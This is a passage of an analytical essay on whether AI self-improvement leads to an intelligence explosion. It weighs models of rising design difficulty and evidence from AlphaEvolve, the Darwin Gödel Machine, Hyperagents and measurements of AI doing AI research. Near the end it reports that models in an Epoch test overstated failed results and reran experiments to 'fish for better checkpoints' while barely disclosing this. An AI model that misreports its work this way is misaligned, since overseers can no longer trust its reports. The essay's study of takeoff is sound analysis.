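The natural reading of "proportionality" is that each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. If generations are equally long, growth is then exponential, which is also how Thorstad reads Chalmers's model. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2% a year. The thesis implies a singularity only with the added assumption that smarter designers also work faster.

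Chalmers does not think self-understanding is required. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected that nobody can design a system more intelligent than people without fully understanding how people think. Chalmers answered that one could copy a brain in software without much theory of how it works, or produce intelligence through artificial evolution or machine learning. So he defends the explosion but not Yudkowsky's account of what sets it off.

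### Self-understanding that arrives gradually

In Bostrom's scenario, a system can suddenly start to apply its whole intelligence to its own design. Sammy Martin's model, in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), replaces the sudden change with a gradual one. He multiplies the system's contribution by a share f, which runs from 0 to 1:

dI/dt = I(c + s·f·I)

Here s sets how powerful self-improvement is overall. Martin describes f as the share of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. This share follows an S-curve that is close to 0 when intelligence is low, reaches one half at the level Martin identifies with human-level AI, and approaches 1 above that. A parameter d sets how steep the curve is, and as d goes to infinity the curve becomes Bostrom's sudden switch. Self-understanding is one natural interpretation of f, but access to computers or permission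 to run experiments could also limit this share.

With a gentle S-curve, growth begins to accelerate earlier, because even a system well below human level can contribute something. In one comparison, the model with d = 0.5 reached human-level AI at time 1.5, while the sudden version reached it only after time 2. The transition was also smoother in the model with d = 0.5.

In another run, Martin set s = 5, c = 1, the starting intelligence to 1 and human-level AI to 3. Without self-improvement, each doubling took 0.7 units of time. He scaled this to about 23 years, the doubling time of the world economy. With a gentle S-curve, the next three doublings took about nine years, four years and one year. With a sudden switch, the old pace continued until the doubling time abruptly fell to about a year.

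Martin called the scaling to the economy irresponsible, and he picked these settings on his second try, so the numbers are an illustration of a pattern, not a forecast. They still show that self-understanding can cause very fast growth even when it arrives gradually. A gradual arrival changes how much warning people get. Both versions end with ε close to 1, because Martin kept Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance.

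### Do these arguments assume what they need to prove?

Thorstad grants that AI might reach human level and improve itself, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect long periods of accelerating growth. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. He thinks a claim as unusual as sustained acceleration deserves very little credence without strong evidence.

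Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a small difference in their ability to design things led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this single example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer.

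Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as the gains from larger datasets and better hardware, plausible but too modest. He thinks others merely restate the conclusion, including the idea that once a system's general reasoning is good enough, it can turn that reasoning on itself and improve rapidly. This idea is very close to Yudkowsky's threshold, and Thorstad says Bostrom offers no evidence for it.

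Bostrom cited Moore's Law as evidence that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, but Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread it. The research effort needed for each doubling was not constant and rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also argues that intelligence has not kept up with hardware. Transistor counts have risen about 33-million-fold since 1972, and he finds it implausible that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction.

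The eighteenfold increase weakens the case for rapid growth less than it seems to. If transistor counts doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings over that period, so each one needed only about 14% more research than the last. Designers whose ability doubled each time would easily outpace that, and ε would be about 0.8 instead of 1. The doubt about intelligence is far more serious, because if design ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, the same 14% eventually makes growth slower than exponential. On these numbers, the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast ability grows with computing power. The chess and Go evidence can't settle that, because a steady gain in Elo points is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

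Chalmers's 2012 reply predates Thorstad's paper, but it contains perhaps the best answer to this kind of objection. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had argued that each generation's gain might be smaller than the last, so that intelligence would approach a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his argument defines each new system as better than the last by at least δ, though he recognised that this leaves open whether such a system will always be possible. His more substantial answer was that smarter systems would keep finding new methods rather than extending a single one forever. Even if algorithms were near their limit, speed and numbers could still make an enormous difference. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years.

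This makes a very large gain plausible, but not sustained acceleration. Chalmers said he had no knockdown argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence is less open to the charge of relying on a single data point, since it covers millions of years, but it stops at human level, where the disputed growth would begin.

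### A threshold that has to stay crossed

Self-understanding can set off an explosion only if gaining it makes a system much better at improving itself. Yudkowsky argues for this directly, and Martin's model shows that the threshold can be gradual. The system also has to keep its understanding as its design changes, a premise that gets much less attention. This premise is built into Martin's model because the S-curve never falls.

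Suppose instead that each new design is somewhat harder for the system to understand, so that after the threshold the usable share of its intelligence falls as I^(−m). This is the earlier model with m in place of q, so the system's own contribution gives ε = 1 − m. If m is 0.9, then by the time intelligence has grown a thousandfold, the system can apply only 0.2% of it to improving itself, yet growth is still accelerating slightly. If m is above 1, the system adds less and less to the percentage growth rate, and growth falls back towards the exponential that outside effort provides. The view can therefore still hold if the system loses some understanding, but a fast takeoff requires the loss to be fairly slow.

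Self-understanding might set off rapid growth because a system that had learned AI theory, and not just the details of its own code, could apply the theory to its successors. It could also prefer designs that it found easy to understand, though it might still be unable to prove anything about a new version before switching to it.

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* argued against this view. The commenter expected a real AI to consist of a fairly small program and a vast network of learned numbers, and thought the network's complexity would probably grow faster than the AI's ability to understand it. Today's neural networks fit this description much better than they fit that of a seed AI with readable source code. In the post, Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea that growing complexity would defeat the designer as a made-up curve, and asked why it should stop progress at or before human level. That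 is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to stop there, but complexity could also slow progress gradually, and the slowing would not have to begin at any particular level.

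## The view that each better design is harder to understand

Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that anything special happens when an AI becomes able to understand and modify itself. When he wrote the essay, around 2014, people were far more intelligent than AI systems, already understood the systems' source code, and were trying to improve it. Improving something much less intelligent than oneself is usually easier than improving one's equal, and an AI that has to improve itself has no superior intelligence to learn from. Tomasik concludes that, if anything, AI should have been "exploding" then.

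Tomasik compares AI to a company trying to catch up with the market leader. Such a company knows what to aim for and can copy the leader's designs, whereas the leader has to come up with something new. He also notes that self-improvement can be exponential and still be slower than ordinary human progress for a long time. Suppose people add 10 points a year to a system that starts at 10 points, while a system that improves itself from the same start gains 10% a year. The self-improving system takes about 39 years to get ahead.

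The earlier model of ability and difficulty helps show how far this argument goes. Suppose the exponents are again p = 1 for ability and q = 0.9 for difficulty, people stay at an intelligence of 100, and the AI starts at 1. While people do the designing, the AI's percentage growth rate falls from 100 (in arbitrary units) at the start to 12.6 when the AI reaches 10, and to 1.6 when it reaches 100 and equals its designers. Tomasik is right about this stretch, because the AI keeps getting harder to improve while its designers stay the same. If the AI then takes over the work, the rate rises slightly, to 2.0 at an intelligence of 1,000 and 2.5 at 10,000, because the designer now improves along with the design. So although improving an equal is much harder than improving an inferior, comparing those two steps doesn't settle whether progress will slow over a long series of steps.

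The history of AI is ambiguous on this question. For decades, programmers were far more intelligent than their AI programs, yet the programs improved slowly. Perhaps, as Tomasik suggests, even these easiest of conditions don't produce an intelligence explosion. But a lack of computing power may have held the field back more than the difficulty of the designs did, and in that case the slow progress is weak evidence about self-understanding.

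### Smarter engineers with harder tasks

Tomasik's more direct doubt is that AI systems might become so "fiendishly complicated" that even small improvements take a long time. He credits Robin Hanson with a similar suggestion, which Hanson had made to Yudkowsky years before their 2008 debate.

In the mailing-list post *Re: Challenge of Design Complexity* (1998), Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen greatly but at a steady rate over the previous century, as the world learned better ways to think and teach. Computers and better communications had also made engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's Law. His explanation was that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

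Yudkowsky objected that better chips improved the engineers' tools but not their brains, an argument similar to his later one about a protected level. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was relying on a "magic something else", an ingredient of intelligence that no ordinary measure captures and nobody has improved in eons. He allowed that such an ingredient might exist but saw no need to assume it.

Yudkowsky's objection concerns p, the rate at which designers improve. If engineers' basic ability did not change, we can't infer from their record how fast a designer with a changing mind would improve. The objection doesn't affect q, because chips did become harder to design and a more intelligent designer would not prevent that. Hanson's examples therefore make it plausible that difficulty rises a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that a self-improving AI could not keep up.

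### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called this difficulty the "complexity brake" in their article *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), which *Existential risk from AI*, an online map of arguments, quotes. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so their theories become more complex. They thought that this slows progress towards understanding human cognition, and that nobody could write the software for a singularity without that understanding.

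AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each of these unlikely by 2045. He argued that even copying a brain would require a good understanding of how its parts behave, and that the complexity brake affects AI research as well as brain science. AI Impacts objects that Allen described the rate of progress only qualitatively. Without comparable measures of how fast these fields advance and how far they have to go, a reader can't tell whether progress will be too slow to produce human-level software by 2045.

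Allen's argument has two further problems when applied to self-improvement. First, brain scientists keep learning about one object that stays the same, whereas a self-improving AI has to understand a new design in every round, and that design could be either more complicated or tidier than the last. Second, AI companies have since built very capable systems without the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought was necessary.

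Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that a brain cannot contain more design information than the genome that builds it. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information after compression, roughly half of it for the brain, and noted that many software systems are more complicated than that. A modest genome produces a brain with trillions of connections, much as a short training program produces a network with a trillion weights. If an AI only has to understand the training program, the complexity of the resulting network need not limit its self-improvement.

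But a short recipe can still be hard to understand well enough to improve. Kurzweil's figure limits how much there is to read, but not how much work it takes to predict the effects of a change. Biologists can read every letter of a human genome, for example, but they still can't predict what most changes to it would do to a person's mathematical ability.

### Where the difficulty might come from in AI research

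Steve Newman, a software engineer, applies the kind of reasoning Allen used about brains to the development of AI in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He starts by arguing that a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to sustain itself. A company that spends $10 million a year on making widgets might pay $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It would save $300,000 a year and need more than 16 years to earn the money back. The research would increase its profits, but by far too little to fund the next round of research.

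Newman expects AI to meet one or more obstacles at about the level of top human experts. By then it will have outgrown the human-written texts it learned from. Further progress will also be harder, because researchers make the easy improvements first, and each change to a complex and finely tuned system takes more effort and achieves less. He also thinks it conceivable that intelligence itself becomes harder to increase much beyond human level, because a mind has to keep track of more facts and subtler connections between them.

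The second obstacle has the most to do with understanding. Newman describes how, as a model and its training process become more complex, it gets harder to find an improvement that doesn't interfere with those already in place. When researchers do find one, they have to do more retuning before the system can benefit from it. Larger models also make each full-scale experiment more expensive. So a training recipe can become harder to improve even if any competent engineer can still read it.

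Newman thinks these obstacles might not prevent a takeoff. He estimates very roughly that full automation might multiply the number of researchers working on AI by 100. He could imagine this doubling the pace of progress for several years, or only sustaining the existing pace a bit longer. Once AI is well above human level, he thinks progress might accelerate rapidly, or rising difficulty might prevent that. To tell which is happening, he would compare the pace of improvement with the growth in research spending. If progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, that counts against a takeoff, since spending has to level off eventually. He would also track how much of the research AI does. When he wrote, he believed AI's share was mostly routine coding and some preparation of training data. AI has since taken on much more.

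In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers a more recent version of the view that takes those changes into account. He accepts that models have become central to their own development. But he thinks a fast takeoff needs three conditions: models keep producing better models in a closed loop, each model brings bigger gains than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three. Lambert calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

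The first friction Lambert names is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, which used automated search to find better network designs, during his doctorate, and says it never changed his job.

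Lambert's next point is that running more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful daily work for 30 or 40, let alone 300. The agents are also similar, so they tend to come up with the same ideas. Lambert illustrates the diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share f of a job can be split among n workers, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f = 0.9, ten workers make the job about 5 times as fast, a hundred make it about 9 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than 10 times as fast.

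The last friction Lambert describes comes from resources and politics. Experiments on the largest models cost enormous sums, and company leaders decide which projects to fund. He grants that this friction isn't substantial, but he doesn't expect better models to remove it.

Only part of this concerns understanding. Lambert separately endorses Allen's complexity brake, and he says that building leading models is incredibly complex and becoming more so. He supports the brake by quoting a passage that says patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because a patent count measures neither the value of inventions nor how hard they are to understand. His first two frictions are better founded, since they come from daily experience of training models, but they may not last, because both depend on the judgement of the best human researchers being scarce. If AI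 matched that judgement, agents could set one another's tasks and weigh many measures at once. Lambert thinks models won't get there soon, because the range of possible research is too wide and its goal too vague to train for. Here he is forecasting how fast AI will become a good researcher, not arguing that a good AI researcher would find its own design too hard to understand.

### How much difficulty it takes to stop acceleration

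Sebastian Benthall worked out what rising difficulty would do to growth. Bostrom's equation divides design effort by recalcitrance, and Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, observes that Bostrom never considers the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. He therefore lets both quantities rise in a straight line:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here aI is the system's own effort and b is the effort of outsiders, such as a team of human researchers. Recalcitrance starts near d and rises by c for every unit of intelligence. If c is zero, recalcitrance is constant and intelligence grows exponentially. If c is positive, b and d matter less and less as I grows, and intelligence ends up growing linearly at a rate of a/c.

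For example, let a, b and d all be 1 and let c be 0.1. Intelligence rises at a speed of 1.8 units per year when I is 1, 5.5 when I is 10, 9.2 when I is 100, and 9.9 when I is 1,000, and it never quite reaches 10. The system's progress seems to speed up for a while, because it gains more units each year. In percentage terms growth slows down throughout, from 182% a year to 55%, 9% and 1%. (Benthall writes that the speed always approaches its limit from below. With enough outside effort at the start, when b/d is larger than a/c, it approaches from above instead.)

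The assumption that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence is more severe than it may sound. Going from an intelligence of 1 to 1.1 requires a gain of 0.1 units. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 requires a gain of 100 units, and each unit takes about 1,000 times as much effort. The same 10% gain is therefore about a million times as hard. The system has only 1,000 times as much effort to put in, so the gain takes about 1,000 times as long.

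If the system's effort equals its intelligence, I, and the effort needed for a 10% gain rises as I^q, then ε = 1 − q, as in Christiano's reply to Roth. The table shows how hard self-improvement would have to become for various kinds of growth.

| Effort for a 10% gain, each time intelligence doubles | The same effort after a thousandfold increase in intelligence | Time a 10% gain then takes | ε |
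|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much | 1,000 times as long | −1 (straight line) |
| 2.14 times as much | about 2,000 times as much | twice as long | −0.1 |
| 2 times as much | 1,000 times as much | as long as at first | 0 (exponential) |
| 1.87 times as much | about 500 times as much | half as long | 0.1 |
| no more | no more | a thousandth as long | 1 |

When growth is slightly superexponential, difficulty rises far less than in Benthall's model, but still enormously. Each design can therefore be much harder to improve than the last while progress accelerates. The rows on either side of exponential growth are also very close together, and Benthall offers no measurements that could distinguish them.

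Benthall says that his model is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. He suggests that recalcitrance could plausibly rise because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. For a stronger argument, he examines prediction, an ability he thinks any intelligent system needs. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy can't improve beyond a perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. He argues that a system can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without data. It can't get data by redesigning itself, because collecting data requires interacting with the outside world.

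This part of the paper is about limits on improvement that could stop even a system that understood itself perfectly. It also gives no estimate of how far away those limits are. If today's systems use far more computation than they need, accuracy and speed could improve for a long time. The point about data is stronger and is consistent with Newman's worry about outgrowing human texts, but it applies more in some fields than in others. A reader of Lambert's essay pointed out that an AI can generate an almost unlimited amount of useful mathematical data. It can do the same with computer programs that it can run and check, but much less easily with medicine or politics.

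### Simple code and complicated weights

Applied to today's AI, the view is that a neural network would have to change its weights, and not just its fairly simple code, to rewrite how it thinks, as a seed AI was meant to do. Those weights mix knowledge and procedure together.

Suppose a network edits its weights to improve its planning and has to be sure that nothing else changes, such as its goals or its knowledge of chemistry. Any one weight may affect many unrelated calculations. The network would have to trace the edit's effect on all of them, and that check could be about as complicated as the weights themselves.

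How quickly such checks get harder depends on what they have to cover. In a network with a trillion weights, checking each weight once takes a trillion steps, while checking every pair of weights takes about 500 billion trillion. Doubling the number of weights doubles the first number and quadruples the second. If capability rose in proportion to the number of weights, these two cases would correspond to the table's rows for exponential and straight-line growth, respectively. Capability probably rises more slowly than that, since much larger networks are often only moderately better, and this would make the brake stronger.

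Many improvements don't need this kind of check. An AI could find a faster way to multiply matrices, or use a chip's memory better, and confirm that the network still gives the same outputs. These gains could be large at first, though they may soon run out. An AI could also train a successor instead of editing its own weights. It might learn to predict the effects of editing weights, much as AI learned to predict how proteins fold. But such predictions might take as much computing power as making the edit and measuring the result.

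The argument from weights is therefore a good reason to doubt that a neural network could safely edit its own weights directly, but it matters much less for a system that improves the training recipe. Newman and Lambert describe growing complexity in the recipe and the work around it, which would slow even a system that never touched its own weights.

### What could offset the difficulty

The most obvious weakness of the view is that the designer gets better too. Newman allows for this when he imagines the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann. They would have many more ideas and learn more from each experiment. Anyone who expects difficulty to keep slowing progress has to argue that it will grow faster than even these abilities, and Newman, Hanson and Tomasik argue only that it might.

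A system might also keep its designs understandable by dividing them into modules. If any two parts of a 1,000-part program may affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to check. If the program is instead divided into 20 modules of 50 parts each, with parts interacting freely only within their own module and each module treating the others as single units, there are about 24,700 pairs, roughly a twentieth as many. More importantly, when the program doubles in size, the number of pairs quadruples in the first design but only about doubles in the second. That would turn Benthall's straight line into exponential growth. If an engineer could improve one module without looking at the rest, the difficulty would hardly rise as the program grew.

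Modular design has drawbacks, however. Neural networks don't learn in neat modules by default, and a network forced to do so might perform worse. Tomasik cites Wirth's law, the observation that software tends to slow down faster than hardware speeds up, to illustrate how quickly software becomes complicated even though programmers value simplicity. He also thinks start-ups exist partly because small systems are easier to change radically than big ones. A self-improving AI could try out new designs in the internal equivalent of start-ups, but showing that a new design works and moving the whole system over to it might take a long time.

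Better tools also help designers cope with complexity. Nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand, so engineers use software that runs on earlier chips. Newman uses chip design as an example of a feedback loop that did not run away. For decades, the tools offset much of the growing difficulty, but not enough to cause an explosion. An AI that built tools for understanding neural networks might be in the same position, with growth close to exponential.

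Tomasik himself gives what may be the best reply to his own side, that digital minds can run fast and copy themselves. AI development could therefore look extremely fast to people even if it becomes very slow from the AI's point of view. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much thought as the one before, and the first takes a human-speed researcher a year, the first ten would take that researcher 113 years and the next ten about 6,500 years. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast, a speed Tomasik uses as an example, would make the first ten in about four days and the next ten in about eight months. The third ten would take it almost 38 years, so the growing difficulty would eventually bring progress nearly to a halt, but only after the AI had made twenty improvements in less than a year.

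This example assumes that an improvement requires only thinking. If each one also needs a training run that takes months, faster thinking saves much less time. Tomasik expects extra copies to bring diminishing returns, since some work can't be divided, and he doubts that any single project would have these advantages to itself. He also cites Hanson's argument that faster minds would raise economic output once but not permanently increase its growth rate. In the growth equation, such a one-time speed-up raises k and leaves ε unchanged. Tomasik adds that even a one-time jump could drastically change the balance of power between people and machines.

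## The view that AI can improve without understanding itself

Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding how brains work. Genes mutated more or less at random, and mutations spread when they helped animals survive and reproduce. The development of today's AI has been partly similar. Training finds weights that nobody designed, and researchers found many of their methods by trial and error. If measurement can replace understanding, an AI can improve its own design or its successor's while knowing very little about why the design works. It only has to propose changes that sometimes help, and recognise which ones did. Its progress then depends on how many trials each improvement takes and the resources each trial uses, not on how hard the design is to understand.

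Evolution is evidence that search can succeed, but it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. Training is much faster because it doesn't search blindly. At each step, the computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's error. Doing this for every weight takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing a trillion weights one at a time would take a trillion runs. Most changes to the training recipe have no such shortcut. To find out whether a new architecture is better, a researcher usually has to train a network with it and test the result. An AI that improves recipes by search has to do the same, so it needs good guesses about which changes to try and trials that take little computation.

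### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses this kind of search to improve computer programs. A person gives it a description of the problem, a simple first program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it then repeats a loop:

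1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model, such as Google's Gemini, proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best of the programs that work correctly go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The database keeps a variety of programs, for instance of different lengths, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The language model was trained on a great deal of human code, so its proposals aren't random in the way mutations are. But it can propose a change that works without an explanation of why it works.

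One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and its speed depends on how it cuts the matrices into tiles. The best tiling varies from chip to chip. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve received no information about the hardware. Using only measured running times, it found ways of tiling that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training. In another project, it found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

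Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a model was helping speed up the training of its own successors. But the feedback was weak. If the kernel accounted for 5% of training time, making it 23% faster would cut the total by about 1%. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. A model that finishes training slightly sooner is no better at finding the next improvement, unless the company uses the saved computing time for more training or more trials.

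The feedback would become stronger only if better models were noticeably better at this kind of search, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type that can run on models with public weights, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. The search procedure may matter more than the model, or the open models may have been about as strong as the ones AlphaEvolve had used.

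People still supply much of the understanding, mostly through the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which describes a contest to write fast kernels, people set the objective, the constraints and the rules for accepting a change, and agents searched within them. When the agents stopped making progress, people switched between GPT and Claude models or had the agents work on a different part of the implementation.

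### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which usually works on other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

The system started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a simple program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed its own test records, proposed a new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its code. The resulting child then took a coding test, starting with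 ten easy checks that it had to pass before moving on to more tasks. Any child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Many of the changes were plain engineering, such as letting later agents view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

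Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, collected the results, with the Polyglot scores coming from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The first agent makes all the modifications | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so each agent modifies the latest version | 23% | 14% |

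An unchanging designer achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Self-improvement added the other 11 by having better agents do the later redesigning. This feedback is real, but ordinary search produced more than half of the gain. On Polyglot, the difference is only five tasks out of 50.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can improve itself without being able to predict the effects of its changes. Li and colleagues point to two agents that both tried to make file editing more precise. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%, and only testing showed which version was worth keeping. In the SWE-bench run, just 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code properly after their parents had modified them.

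However, the parents guided their changes by reading their own code and failures. This partial understanding presumably explains how 80 rounds could be enough, whereas natural selection would have needed far more.

Scores were also an imperfect guide to choosing parents. In the line that led to the best agent, the agents produced at rounds 4 and 56 performed worse than their parents. A version that chose parents greedily by score reached only 39.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor covered by the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are.

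Some of the gains carried over to a different model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent's program, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% in the original program. But the system never changed a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computation. Even without training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

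### A successor that edits its way of improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine works only if an agent that is better at the test is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, since modifying an agent is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The machine also had a handwritten step that turned test results into instructions for the next modification, and no agent could change this step.

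Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that can rewrite both parts. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for coding. They also got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, on which the earlier system did poorly without customisation.

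The most relevant experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving. The team gave hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They were still effective at producing better graders, and nearly all of this advantage came from the modifying part. While developing, the hyperagents had given themselves a lasting memory and a way of tracking their performance, which are useful for improving almost anything.

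This comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea of an AI with no "protected" level, though several parts of the system remained out of its reach:

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people chose, including a kernel for training Gemini | The proposing model's weights during the search, the search loop, the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and working methods | The model's weights, the archive and selection rules, the instruction step, the tests |
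| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making modifications | The model's weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the selection rule |

All three avoided the weights, the hardest part of the design to understand, by improving code that a competent programmer can read. The hyperagents paper acknowledges that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Establishing that would require running such a system for many rounds and checking whether equal gains took less and less work. The published scores can't show this, because a benchmark percentage stops at 100.

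### How much AI research AI already does

Companies are applying AI to a much wider range of research than these experiments covered. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

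By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that AI at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, and that about 30,000 agents were running at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. No area had reached level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem and deploy the solution by itself.

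The estimate rests on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

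If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or lower, because people have to supervise AI and check its work. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang argues that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. He also thinks AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, so a self-improving loop may stop after the first round.

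AI is getting better at choosing what to do next, though. Anthropic gave Claude difficult points from real research sessions and compared its choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Two tests of whole research projects

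Choosing a good next step is easier than carrying a project from a question to a result. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of the whole process, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

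Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure. But the method slowed training, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one happened to score well. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even this improvement seemed to come from existing methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models wrote up their results as if they had succeeded. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its report mentioned them only in passing.

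Epoch then tested models with prior knowledge of the answer. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also began to build the method, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used human judges instead of an automated score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credit, plus GPU time. Each unpublished paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission. One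 of the agent's papers received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

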